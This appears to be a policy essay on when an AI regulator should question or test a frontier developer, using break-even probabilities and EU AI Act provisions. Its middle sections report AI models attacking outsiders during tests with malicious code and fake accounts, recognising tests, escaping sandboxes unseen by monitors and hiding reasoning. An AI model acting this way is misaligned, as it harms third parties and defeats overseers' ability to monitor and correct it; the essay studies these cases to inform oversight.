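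Studies after approval are often slow. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department examined drugs that the FDA had approved early, on the condition that the companies later confirm the benefits. Of 104 applications with unfinished trials, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date. These trials concerned benefit rather than safety, but companies have the same reason to delay either kind, since they can sell the drug in the meantime. Some companies fall behind in good faith because they struggle to recruit patients, who have little reason to join a trial and perhaps get a placebo when a doctor can prescribe the drug.

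The fines for missing a required safety study are small compared with a major drug's sales. The FDA's guidance gives a limit of $250,000 per violation, which grows if the company persists but cannot exceed $10 million in one proceeding. Vioxx earned Merck about $2.5 billion in 2003, so the $10 million maximum would have equaled roughly a day and a half of sales. The FDA can also stop a company that breaks the rules from shipping the drug, but this would deprive patients who need it, so companies may doubt that the agency would do it.

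Routine checks can also lapse. Between 2007 and 2016, the law required the FDA to summarize the reports on each new drug 18 months after approval or after 10,000 people had used it, whichever came later. Congress replaced this requirement with a duty to publish best practices for FDA staff, which the agency completed in 2024 (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA finalizes best practices guide for postmarketing safety studies*). The old rule required a review without any suspicion of a problem, so the FDA had to look even at drugs with apparently clean records.

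The most serious objection to making companies prove safety first is the cost. Estimates of the cost of bringing one new drug to market, including spending on failed drugs, range from about $1 billion to $2.6 billion. Approval also takes time, and patients who could have benefited go without. Supporters reply that someone has to pay for the evidence, and that the company knows the product best and earns the profits. They can also point to thalidomide. But the victims of a bad drug are easier to count than the people who died waiting for a good one, so a regulator probably has more to fear from approving a drug too early than too late.

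Much of that expense goes into the large trials that show whether a drug works. An authority that only wanted to learn about dangerous AI models could skip such trials and adopt the 15-day reports and the power to order studies. But it would start with less evidence than the FDA, which already has the full trial results when the first bad report arrives.

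## How to set a threshold from probabilities and costs

Congress built up the FDA's thresholds over decades, often after a disaster. An authority starting from scratch can instead try to calculate its thresholds by comparing the cost of each investigative step with the harm it is likely to prevent. The estimates may be badly wrong, but the calculation at least shows which ones matter.

### Two ways to be wrong

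An authority deciding whether to investigate can make two mistakes. It can investigate a harmless company, which wastes the company's money and the authority's, or it can fail to investigate a dangerous one. Raising the threshold makes the first mistake less likely and the second more likely.

In an ordinary US civil trial, the plaintiff wins if the claim is more likely true than not. Judges defend this rule by arguing that a mistake against either side is equally bad. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard professor of law and economics, objects in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that the rule ignores the stakes. A sensible doctor recommends a cheap, harmless treatment even to patients who probably don't need it, but reserves a dangerous one for patients who almost certainly do. A request for documents does relatively little harm, so a small chance of trouble may be enough to justify it.

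### The break-even probability

Whether a step is worth taking depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the company has a real problem.
- *q* is the probability that the step finds the problem, if there is one, and averts the harm.
- *L* is the loss averted.
- *C* is the full cost of the step to the authority, the company and anyone else it affects.

The authority and the company bear *C* whatever the step finds. The step averts *L* only if there is a problem and the step succeeds, which happens with probability *p* × *q*. So it is worth taking when

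*p* × *q* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *q* × *L* gives the break-even probability, *C* / (*q* × *L*), which is the evidentiary threshold.

Suppose that a problem at a developer would cause a loss of $1 billion and that each step has a 20% chance of finding the problem and averting the loss. Then *q* × *L* is $200 million.

| | Information demand | Model testing, with a delayed release |
|---|---|---|
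| Full cost | $0.5 million | $20 million |
| Break-even probability | 0.25% | 10% |
| Harmless companies for each dangerous one at break-even | 399 | 9 |

If the authority sent demands to 400 companies, each with a 0.25% chance of a problem, the total cost would be $200 million and on average one company would be dangerous. If the demand to that company had a one-in-five chance of averting a $1 billion loss, the expected benefit would also be $200 million. An authority can therefore set its threshold correctly and still find nothing almost every time. By the same reasoning, the SEC's many closed matters do not show that it opens too many.

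Using the same *q* for both steps is a simplification, since testing will often find things that documents don't. If testing had a 50% chance of success, the threshold for testing would fall to 4%.

*Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) presents a mathematical model of inspectors and firms with nearly the same rule. In the situation it examines, skipping an audit raises expected losses if the audit costs less than the chance of a violation, times the chance that the audit would detect it, times the net harm.

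Officials may be tempted to count only their own costs. If a $0.5 million demand takes $50,000 of the authority's time and $450,000 of the company's, ignoring the company's share would set the threshold at 0.025%, a tenth of what it should be. An official who wants to punish a critic would count the company's costs as a benefit.

Suppose that 1% of companies in Fennimore AI's position have a serious problem, and that half of those companies and 5% of the others would produce an email like the engineer's. Out of 10,000 companies, 100 have a serious problem and 50 of them produce an email, as do 495 of the other 9,900. The email therefore raises the probability of a serious problem from 1% to 50 in 545, or about 9%. That is more than enough for an information demand but just short of the 10% needed for testing.

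The authority could have sent the demand without the email, because the initial 1% probability of a problem was four times the demand's break-even probability. So the "official curiosity" rule can make economic sense if the demand is cheap and problems are not too rare. Testing would have broken even if the email had been eleven times as likely with a problem as without one, instead of ten times. Nobody can judge an email that precisely, so an authority this close to the break-even point should look for more information.

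This calculation treats an inquiry like a medical test, which does not change how the patient behaved beforehand. Kaplow thinks this approach suits decisions about future conduct, such as licensing, but not cases where the prospect of a penalty affects what people do. An AI inquiry involves both future conduct and deterrence. The calculation omits the possibility that a developer expecting questions about its logs will keep better ones, or that another will abandon a harmless project to avoid being questioned. Deterrence can also protect harmless companies. When inquiries start from visible harm, weaker enforcement leads to more harm, and so to more inquiries in which investigators may suspect the wrong company.

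### Buying information for the next step

Most inquiries have several stages. In *Multistage Adjudication* (2013), Kaplow argues that each stage costs something and produces information that helps decide whether to continue. It usually makes sense to take cheap, informative steps early, as doctors do, because the results may make the expensive ones unnecessary.

Suppose that Fennimore's logs and messages would look alarming 80% of the time if there is a real problem and 10% of the time if there isn't. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the documents avert harm only by helping the authority decide whether to test the model. Alarming documents would raise the probability of a problem from 9% to about 45%, and reassuring ones would lower it to about 2%. If the authority tested the model immediately, it would lose about $1.7 million on average. If it asked for the documents first and tested only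 if they were alarming, it would gain about $10.9 million on average.

On these assumptions, asking for documents first is the best choice when the probability of a problem is between about 1.7% and 32%. Above 32%, the authority should go straight to testing, because the risk would be too high to rely on reassuring documents. Below 1.7%, it should do nothing. At 1%, for example, even alarming documents would raise the probability only to 7.5%, so the authority would spend $0.5 million on an answer that could not change its decision. The threshold for demanding documents is higher here than in the table because the documents no longer avert any harm directly.

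The EU AI Act's order for compliance checks, information first and testing second, suits a 9% suspicion but would waste time at 40%.

Kaplow shows that the evidence required shouldn't always rise at each stage, contrary to what lawyers commonly assume, partly because money already spent no longer counts. If the authority has spent $18 million of a $20 million test and the results come only at the end, finishing costs $2 million. The break-even probability for finishing is then 1%, far below the 10% required to begin. This is awkward for the company, because testing may continue even as the case against it weakens.

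Kaplow points out that if later stages are so strict that almost no case survives them, the resources spent on starting may largely be wasted. With Fennimore's water-plant model, for example, if the authority has no power over a dangerous model that breaks no rule, *q* depends on whether Fennimore chooses to fix the problem or publicity forces it to. An information demand could then be not worth sending, even if it took little effort.

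The threshold also depends on who normally holds the evidence. Kaplow finds that when companies typically have all the information about a kind of wrongdoing, this may favor continuing an inquiry on weak evidence, because a stricter rule would let most offenders go. But if such wrongdoing usually leaves traces outside the company, the absence of any is a reason to stop. Internal deployment is closer to the first case.

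### When waiting makes the harm permanent

In the documents example, waiting did no harm. But if someone copies a model's weights, no later order can recall every copy, so each month of delay may reduce the chance that an inquiry will avert the harm.

Suppose *q* starts at 20% and halves every three months. The testing threshold is then 10% today, 20% in three months and 40% in six. If an authority waits three months and its evidence doubles the probability from 9% to 18%, it is no closer to the threshold.

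Delay can also change which step should come first. Suppose the probability of a problem is 20%. If Fennimore can produce its documents overnight, asking for them before testing is worth about $26.7 million on average, compared with $20 million for testing immediately. If the documents take three months, asking first is worth about $10.7 million, so the authority should test the model now.

This reasoning does not apply to every harm. If a chatbot has overcharged its customers, the company can refund them next year with interest, so *q* hardly falls and the authority can wait for better evidence. For irreversible harms, a way to gain time that imposes little burden may be worth more than either demanding documents or testing. An order to preserve logs, for example, prevents some of the fall in *q*.

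### Nobody knows the probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using such numbers. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there is no comparable record of AI causing human extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more. The median superforecaster, a person with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.38%. Forecasters' track records don't help much either, because by Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation, it could take around a hundred million forecasts to expose a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1%.

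Their objection is strong against using these forecasts to justify costly policies, such as restrictions on releasing open models. It is weaker against a document request, because the authority only needs to know whether *p* exceeds the break-even probability. If experts put the chance of a problem at Fennimore anywhere between 0.5% and 12%, they would all support a $0.5 million demand under the first set of assumptions but disagree about testing.

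Evidence can also change estimates of *p* and reduce disagreement about them. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several specified abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. A test result could therefore raise the estimate fivefold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters saw one another's estimates and the results of a randomized trial of whether AI improved people's laboratory skills. Their forecasts of biological risk then converged, and most fell slightly.

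Officials cannot derive *q* from an estimate of *p*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that a 20% forecast gives little indication of whether a particular action would change the outcome. The UK government kept a flu pandemic at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, as *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recounts, but its preparations did not allow for a virus that spreads through people without symptoms.

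### A large enough loss justifies anything

A more serious difficulty is that a very large *L* can push the threshold close to zero. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI gave many more science graduates the ability to make a virus as complex as influenza and to plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. It values the extra deaths at about $100 billion a year, which implies a loss of roughly $12 trillion per epidemic. With *q* at 20%, the threshold for a $20 million test falls from 10% to about 1 in 120,000. The threshold for the $0.5 million demand falls to about 1 in 5 million, which an anonymous letter about almost any company would meet. Treating human extinction as an infinite loss would reduce the threshold to zero.

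Kaplow accepts that the threshold should be very low when the possible harm is great, which seems right for cheap steps. For expensive ones, the main mistake in the calculation is to leave *q* at 20%. If Fennimore turned an attacker away, the attacker might use another company's model, so testing Fennimore's model might have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the epidemic. That would put the threshold back at about 1.7%. A single investigative step is usually less likely to prevent a bigger catastrophe.

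A government can also ignore very small probabilities. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that it considers less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year, or more than two years away. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, these cutoffs exclude the novel, uncertain risks that advanced AI poses. Some forecasts, however, now put AI risks well above the 1 in 100,000 line. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collectively gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85%. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but a probability floor still would not restrain an authority that used such estimates.

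An evidence requirement would restrain the authority better. As in the EHA case, the rule could require the authority to have a "more-than-theoretical basis" for its suspicion, however bad the possible injury. The authority would have to identify a fact about Fennimore that is clearly more likely if there is a problem than if there isn't. The imagined disaster is equally large for every frontier developer, so its size is no reason to test Fennimore before its competitors.

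### Companies that know the trigger

Companies can also change the evidence. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models a vendor that chooses how auditable its product will be before anyone knows whether it will cause harm, and a regulator that can act only if there is usable evidence. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models a developer that sees which harms an auditor is measuring most closely and shifts its efforts toward reducing them. The harms that nobody measures may then get less attention.

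If an alarming message triggers an inquiry, Fennimore's managers may start discussing problems by phone instead of in writing. Suppose its documents would then look alarming only 30% of the time when there is a problem, instead of 80%. The value of asking for documents first would fall from $10.9 million to about $2.6 million. Clean files would lower the probability of a problem only from 9% to about 7%, so they would provide little reassurance. A company that kept honest records would also attract more inquiries than one that kept none.

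The authority can respond by requiring companies to keep certain logs and by treating a missing log as evidence. It can also check some companies at random, which gives them no trigger to avoid, or get information from the cloud companies that rent them computers. None of these measures can recover a conversation that nobody wrote down, which is one reason emails from engineers who resign are valuable.

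### Small firms

A total cost in dollars does not show who pays it. A $0.5 million demand is 0.1% of a year's revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million cutoff and 10% for a start-up with $5 million. If the start-up gives up a useful product because it cannot afford the lawyers, the lost product belongs in *C* and raises the threshold. A smaller company may also have fewer users who could be harmed, which lowers *L* and raises the threshold further. But a model that can attack water plants is just as dangerous if its developer has only five employees.

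Kaplow considers activities so dangerous that officials must inspect nearly everyone who undertakes them. He argues that if inspecting a very small operator costs more than its work is worth, society may be better off if it never starts, even if it would have been careful. For less dangerous work, the authority could send small firms a shorter list of questions or pay for the testing itself. Paying would not reduce *C*, but it would give officials a reason to count the cost properly.

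## Why some AI risks can be shown only after deployment

An investigative step is worth its cost only if it has some chance of finding the problem. People who doubt that an early inquiry could find much often argue that some AI risks are provable only after deployment. They can mean three different things:

- The risk does not exist before release, because it depends on what other people do with the model.
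- The risk exists before release, but tests miss it.
- The company has evidence of the risk before release, but nobody outside does.

If a risk does not exist yet, investigators will find no evidence of it in a company's documents, however low the threshold for demanding them. If the evidence is already in the company's files, they may obtain it within a week. If existing tests miss the risk, the authority needs better tests, but it cannot run them under a rule that requires an alarming result first.

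### Risks that depend on what happens after release

Suppose Fennimore AI sells a model that can operate other software, and in June a power company connects the model to the system that runs its substations. Until June the model had no way to cause a blackout, so no document at Fennimore would have described that danger. Customers can also give a model new passwords, instructions or other models to work with. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain it to remove its safety training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI warned that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities.

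For risks that can be shown only after deployment, suitable triggers for an inquiry are events after release, such as an incident, a jump in the number of users or a new kind of access. The developer may also lack the information an inquiry needs. If a power company uses the model, for example, only that company knows what it connected the model to. An AI authority would therefore want the power to question third parties, which the US antitrust division already has.

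But a developer can take this argument too far. Fennimore could not have known which customer would connect its model to a substation, but it could have guessed that someone would connect the model to something important. It could have tested the model on a simulated power grid before release.

### Failures too rare to show up in a test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that tests typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. By the rule of three, a test of 1,000 queries with no failures is still consistent with a failure rate of about 1 in 333, or about 3 million failures in a billion queries.

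A developer can learn more from the same 1,000 queries by measuring how close each one came to producing a failure. Researchers calculated the probability that a query would get a particular harmful answer, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical, even if the model nearly always refused. The highest probability in a set of queries usually rises as the set grows, and the researchers found that it rises in a regular way. If that probability is written as a power of ten, the size of the exponent shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

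In a hypothetical example, the worst of 100 queries gets a harmful answer once in a million tries (10^-6), and the worst of 1,000 gets one once in 10,000 tries (10^-4). If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will get a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. Evaluators can therefore predict harmful answers from a test that produced none.

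Forecasts of the risk of misuse at 90,000 queries, based on only 900, came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. That is rough, but an authority deciding whether to send a letter doesn't need much more. The method assumes that the test queries resemble the real ones, but people who want harmful help will change their approach when it fails. Each forecast also rests on only the ten highest scores, so one odd query can distort it. The method can measure only harms that someone has already thought of.

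Developers also want to see what a rare failure looks like before it happens. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic examples of such failures. No earlier training method beat the simplest approach of sampling answers until some failures turn up, then training the model further on those. This approach needs about ten million answers to find a failure that happens once in ten million.

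### Models that recognize a test

A test can also mislead because the model behaves differently during it than after deployment. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave several models a cybersecurity challenge with internet access and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of 122 runs a model acted against real people or organizations outside the challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

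Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, then put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its written reasoning for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
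| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's newer models look far safer than Mythos 5, but their written reasoning also mentioned much more often that the task might be a test of their behavior. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned this in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become safer or just better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

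GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because of obstacles, so its attack rate might rise in a setting with fewer of them. Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could process, and Järviniemi and colleagues think longer tests might have produced more attacks. The tests could also overstate the risk. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra described the results of its actions as fabricated in its reasoning, so it might behave better, or worse, where the consequences are real.

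When models can recognize tests, it is mostly clean results that become less informative. Suppose that 1% of frontier models have a serious tendency to attack outsiders, and that a test catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A clean result then lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.4%. If the test catches only 10% of the dangerous models because the rest recognize it, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 0.9%. An alarming result would still raise it to about 9%, as much as the engineer's email did for Fennimore.

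Asking the model does not solve the problem. In replays of the July incident, Mythos 5 kept attacking even in versions where it was asked directly and said that an attack would harm a real person. Most of the other models in the replays did the same.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert abilities and recognize tests more often than the company believes, and that abilities may change suddenly as models grow. A rule that allowed compelled testing only after an alarming result would repeat the mistake Congress made with chemicals in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976.

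### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called the chain of thought, is some of the best evidence of why a model did something, and AISI's researchers considered it crucial to understanding their own incident. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring it but warns that the opportunity to do so may be fragile.

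Later evidence supports the warning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report from AISI's tests that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models managed problems of at most about 6 minutes.

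AISI also had models try to leave simulated sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, against less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Still, the trend is bad for anyone who expects to reconstruct events from a model's records. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) likewise concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

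A model's written reasoning can also be wrong. During the July incident, Mythos 5 reasoned on poor grounds that the maintainer was part of the simulation. Anthropic's analysis of a similar incident of its own suggested that its monitor would probably have missed the attack because the faulty reasoning made it look acceptable.

At Fennimore, the authority would want to know whether the model hid what it did to the logging tool. A model from 2025 might well have written down its plan, but a newer one might not have, so the authority should request records of the model's actions as well as its reasoning. It should also ask soon, since it will probably learn less from a document request with each new generation of models.

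### Tests that found the problem

Tests before release catch problems. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do.

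Even the AISI incident partly supports testing before deployment. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in 60% of the simulated runs, so five runs would have had about a 99% chance of revealing the behavior at least once. But AISI built the test only after the incident. A risk like this one can seem provable only after deployment because nobody ran the right test earlier.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case is more reassuring about testing than about government inquiries. OpenAI designed the tests, set the standard and decided how to respond to the result. If it had released the model anyway, an authority without access to those tests might not have known about the result.

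### What only the company knows

In October 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, published a review that partly shows how much an outsider can establish from a company's own evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals that their developer did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing.

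The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, not because of its safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal report that the public one left out made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. So a careful outsider with one confidential document could find weak points in the company's argument but could not confirm its conclusion.

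METR had much more access for a second review, about the risks of using AI to automate AI research. Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The extra access may not explain this more specific finding, since the two reviews cover different risks, but there is other evidence that access helps. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

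A developer could tell a regulator how long its models work without human direction and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. A company could probably collect most facts like these in a few days. When the evidence already exists and the main obstacle is that nobody outside the company has seen it, routine reports and information demands that don't require suspicion suit the problem best.

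Sometimes a company has evidence of an incident and does not know it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which its models had entered outsiders' systems during tests. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic had held the evidence of the January incident for about seven months before a reporting deadline that runs from discovery would have started.

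### Harm before release

In all four incidents, the models did the damage during testing. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists similar cases at other companies. Google's Gemini broke out of a test environment run by another firm and hacked several companies. OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May, and independent researchers discovered this only months later.

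If a government inquiry can begin only after market release, it will come too late for risks that can be shown once a model is in use inside the company. It may never begin for a model that a company builds only for its own use. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that can change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Companies also keep modifying these systems without issuing distinct versions, so an assessment made in March may no longer be accurate in May.

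A model that the public can buy may also do AI research or maintain its developer's core systems, so Charnock and colleagues define internal deployment by the work a model does rather than by whether it is on sale. A regulator can learn little from a release test about how the same model behaves with access to the company's training code.

A better trigger would be the day a company first gives a model this kind of work. That day is not hard to identify, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* describes a review the company carries out before deploying a model internally.

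Problems during testing can delay further tests. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the July incident and resumed most of its work only around the beginning of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For about two months, the government had less of the evidence that an inquiry might depend on.

### Ranking the evidence

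An authority might hold five kinds of evidence about a developer. The table puts the most telling at the top.

| Evidence | What it shows | When it usually arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | What the model did in real conditions | Late, sometimes months after the event |
| Alarming test result | What the model can or will do in the test's conditions | Often before release, if the company shares it |
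| Whistleblower's account | What people inside the company knew | Unpredictably, often after something has gone wrong |
| Breach of the safety plan | The company did not do what it promised | Often before release |
| Refusal to answer | Information is still missing | As soon as someone asks |

The earliest evidence is usually the weakest, so an authority that waits for an incident will have its best evidence after the harm has occurred.

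An incident justifies prompt questions and probably testing, but it doesn't settle what went wrong. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which made up web search results after testers inserted false, defamatory material about Anthropic into the real ones. This looked like deception, but closer inspection showed that the model had treated the material as an attempt to manipulate it, and it had been trained to ignore such attempts.

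A whistleblower's account ranks below a test result because the authority has to check it, and the whistleblower may have misunderstood something or may hold a grudge. The account ranks higher if documents support it.

A breach of the safety plan is easy to prove, because the authority can compare the plan with what the company did. But a skipped test is a much more serious breach than a report filed a week late, because it leaves a question about the model unanswered.

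A company's refusal to answer a voluntary question is weak evidence of a serious problem, because the company may be following its lawyers' advice or protecting trade secrets. If 30% of companies with a serious problem would refuse and 20% of the others would too, a refusal raises the probability of a problem from 1% to about 1.5%. That justifies little more than a compulsory demand for the answer. A refusal is stronger evidence if the other frontier developers have all answered the same question. If only 2% of companies without a serious problem would refuse, the probability rises to about 13%, which is enough to justify testing under the assumptions used for Fennimore.

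## The triggers in AI laws and bills

Most AI laws now in force let an authority question a frontier developer without any evidence against the company, such as an incident or an alarming test result. They differ much more on when the authority may test a model and when it may block one.

### Which companies the laws cover

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly a risk of large-scale harm in the EU from the most capable models. Under *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The threshold in California's SB 53 is 10^26, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations can face the EU's full set of duties without being covered by the California law.

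A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU line, or of learning that it will. This partly solves the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, because the company has to come forward first. If it doesn't, the Commission can classify the model itself, using criteria in an annex to the Act that include the model's reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The exposure route in US chemical law works similarly.

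De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts training compute as a screen but not as a definition of risk. Developers can plan a training run to stay just under the threshold, more efficient methods produce more capable models with the same compute, and a small amount of further training can change what a model does. SB 53 counts compute from later training toward its total, which helps only if that training uses a lot of compute.

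The duties in the EU's AI Act apply to providers that put a model on the EU market. A recital in the Act suggests that a model used only for internal processes falls outside them, unless those processes are essential to a product that others use or the processes affect people's rights. Whether the Act covered the Fennimore AI model that switched off the logging tool might depend on whether the code the model was working on ended up in a product the company sells.

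### Asking questions in the EU

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand the documentation that the Act already requires a provider to keep, plus any other information that is "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The article does not mention suspicion. The AI Office sent its first requests to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), and is unlikely to have suspected every one of them of a violation. A provider that gives a misleading answer can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

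This threshold is close to the one in *Morton Salt*, though "necessary" is stricter than "relevant". EU competition law also uses "necessary", but the ruling against the cement questionnaire concerned an investigation that was already well under way. A court would probably expect less detail from the AI Office in a first round of letters.

A company can also attract questions by not signing the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission helped to produce and which providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission tells companies that haven't signed, in its guidelines, to expect more requests for information and to provide more detail. Refusing to sign is very weak evidence of a violation, but it leaves the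 AI Office knowing less about the company, which is a fair reason to ask it for more information.

Outsiders can also send evidence to the AI Office. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) if it thinks the model's provider has broken the Act. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has also opened a tool for whistleblowers. The US antitrust division could question a developer's cloud company, but the AI Office could not do so under Article 91, which covers only the provider.

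### Testing in the EU

Article 92's two grounds for testing a model set quite different thresholds.

The European Commission can test for compliance when the answers it already has are insufficient, much as with the 2016 test orders for chemicals. It does not need evidence of danger, but it must first ask the provider for information and explain why the answers fall short. An evasive reply would probably justify testing, and an honest one might too if the provider has never run the relevant test.

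The other ground, investigating systemic risk, applies only to models in the systemic-risk group. The article allows testing "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel, so the AI Office can also act without one. Christoph describes the power more narrowly, as one that an alert makes available. The article sets no minimum level of evidence, such as the "more-than-theoretical basis" that the EPA needed for the chemical EHA.

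Other parts of the article impose some limits. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, although the Board has no veto. A request for access must state its "purpose and reasons", whereas a request for information need only state its purpose. If the only reason given were that the model is powerful, a provider could ask the EU courts to annul the decision, as Michelin did with its inspection, but it would normally have to let the testers in while it waited for a ruling.

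The July 2026 regulation on evaluations also requires that the access the European Commission requests be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Ordinary access through a programming interface may be enough to evaluate what a model writes. To find out whether a model hides its actions from its developer, evaluators might need access to the servers it runs on and the same access as the provider's engineers. The regulation allows both, and it forbids providers from adding technical obstacles that would undermine the evaluation.

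The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with any provider, and whether they had contracts with one in the previous 12 months. These rules may be hard to satisfy, since many people who know how to test frontier models have worked with the companies that build them.

The Act gives the Commission no power to search the offices of a general-purpose model's provider. Employee-level access partly makes up for this because it would let evaluators see how a model behaves, but it would not show them what managers wrote to one another about the model.

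### The scientific panel's alert

The European Commission recruited the panel's 60 members to advise the AI Office. They can alert the office to a concrete risk or to a model that they suspect belongs in the systemic-risk group. An alert requires "reason to suspect", which is close to reasonable suspicion, except that the experts suspect a danger rather than an offence.

The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) also requires a simple majority of the panel's members to vote for an alert, which means 31 of the 60. One expert with strong evidence would have to persuade 30 others, many of whom may specialize in something else. The vote protects providers from a single alarmist, but it could be slow, and an absence has the same effect as a vote against.

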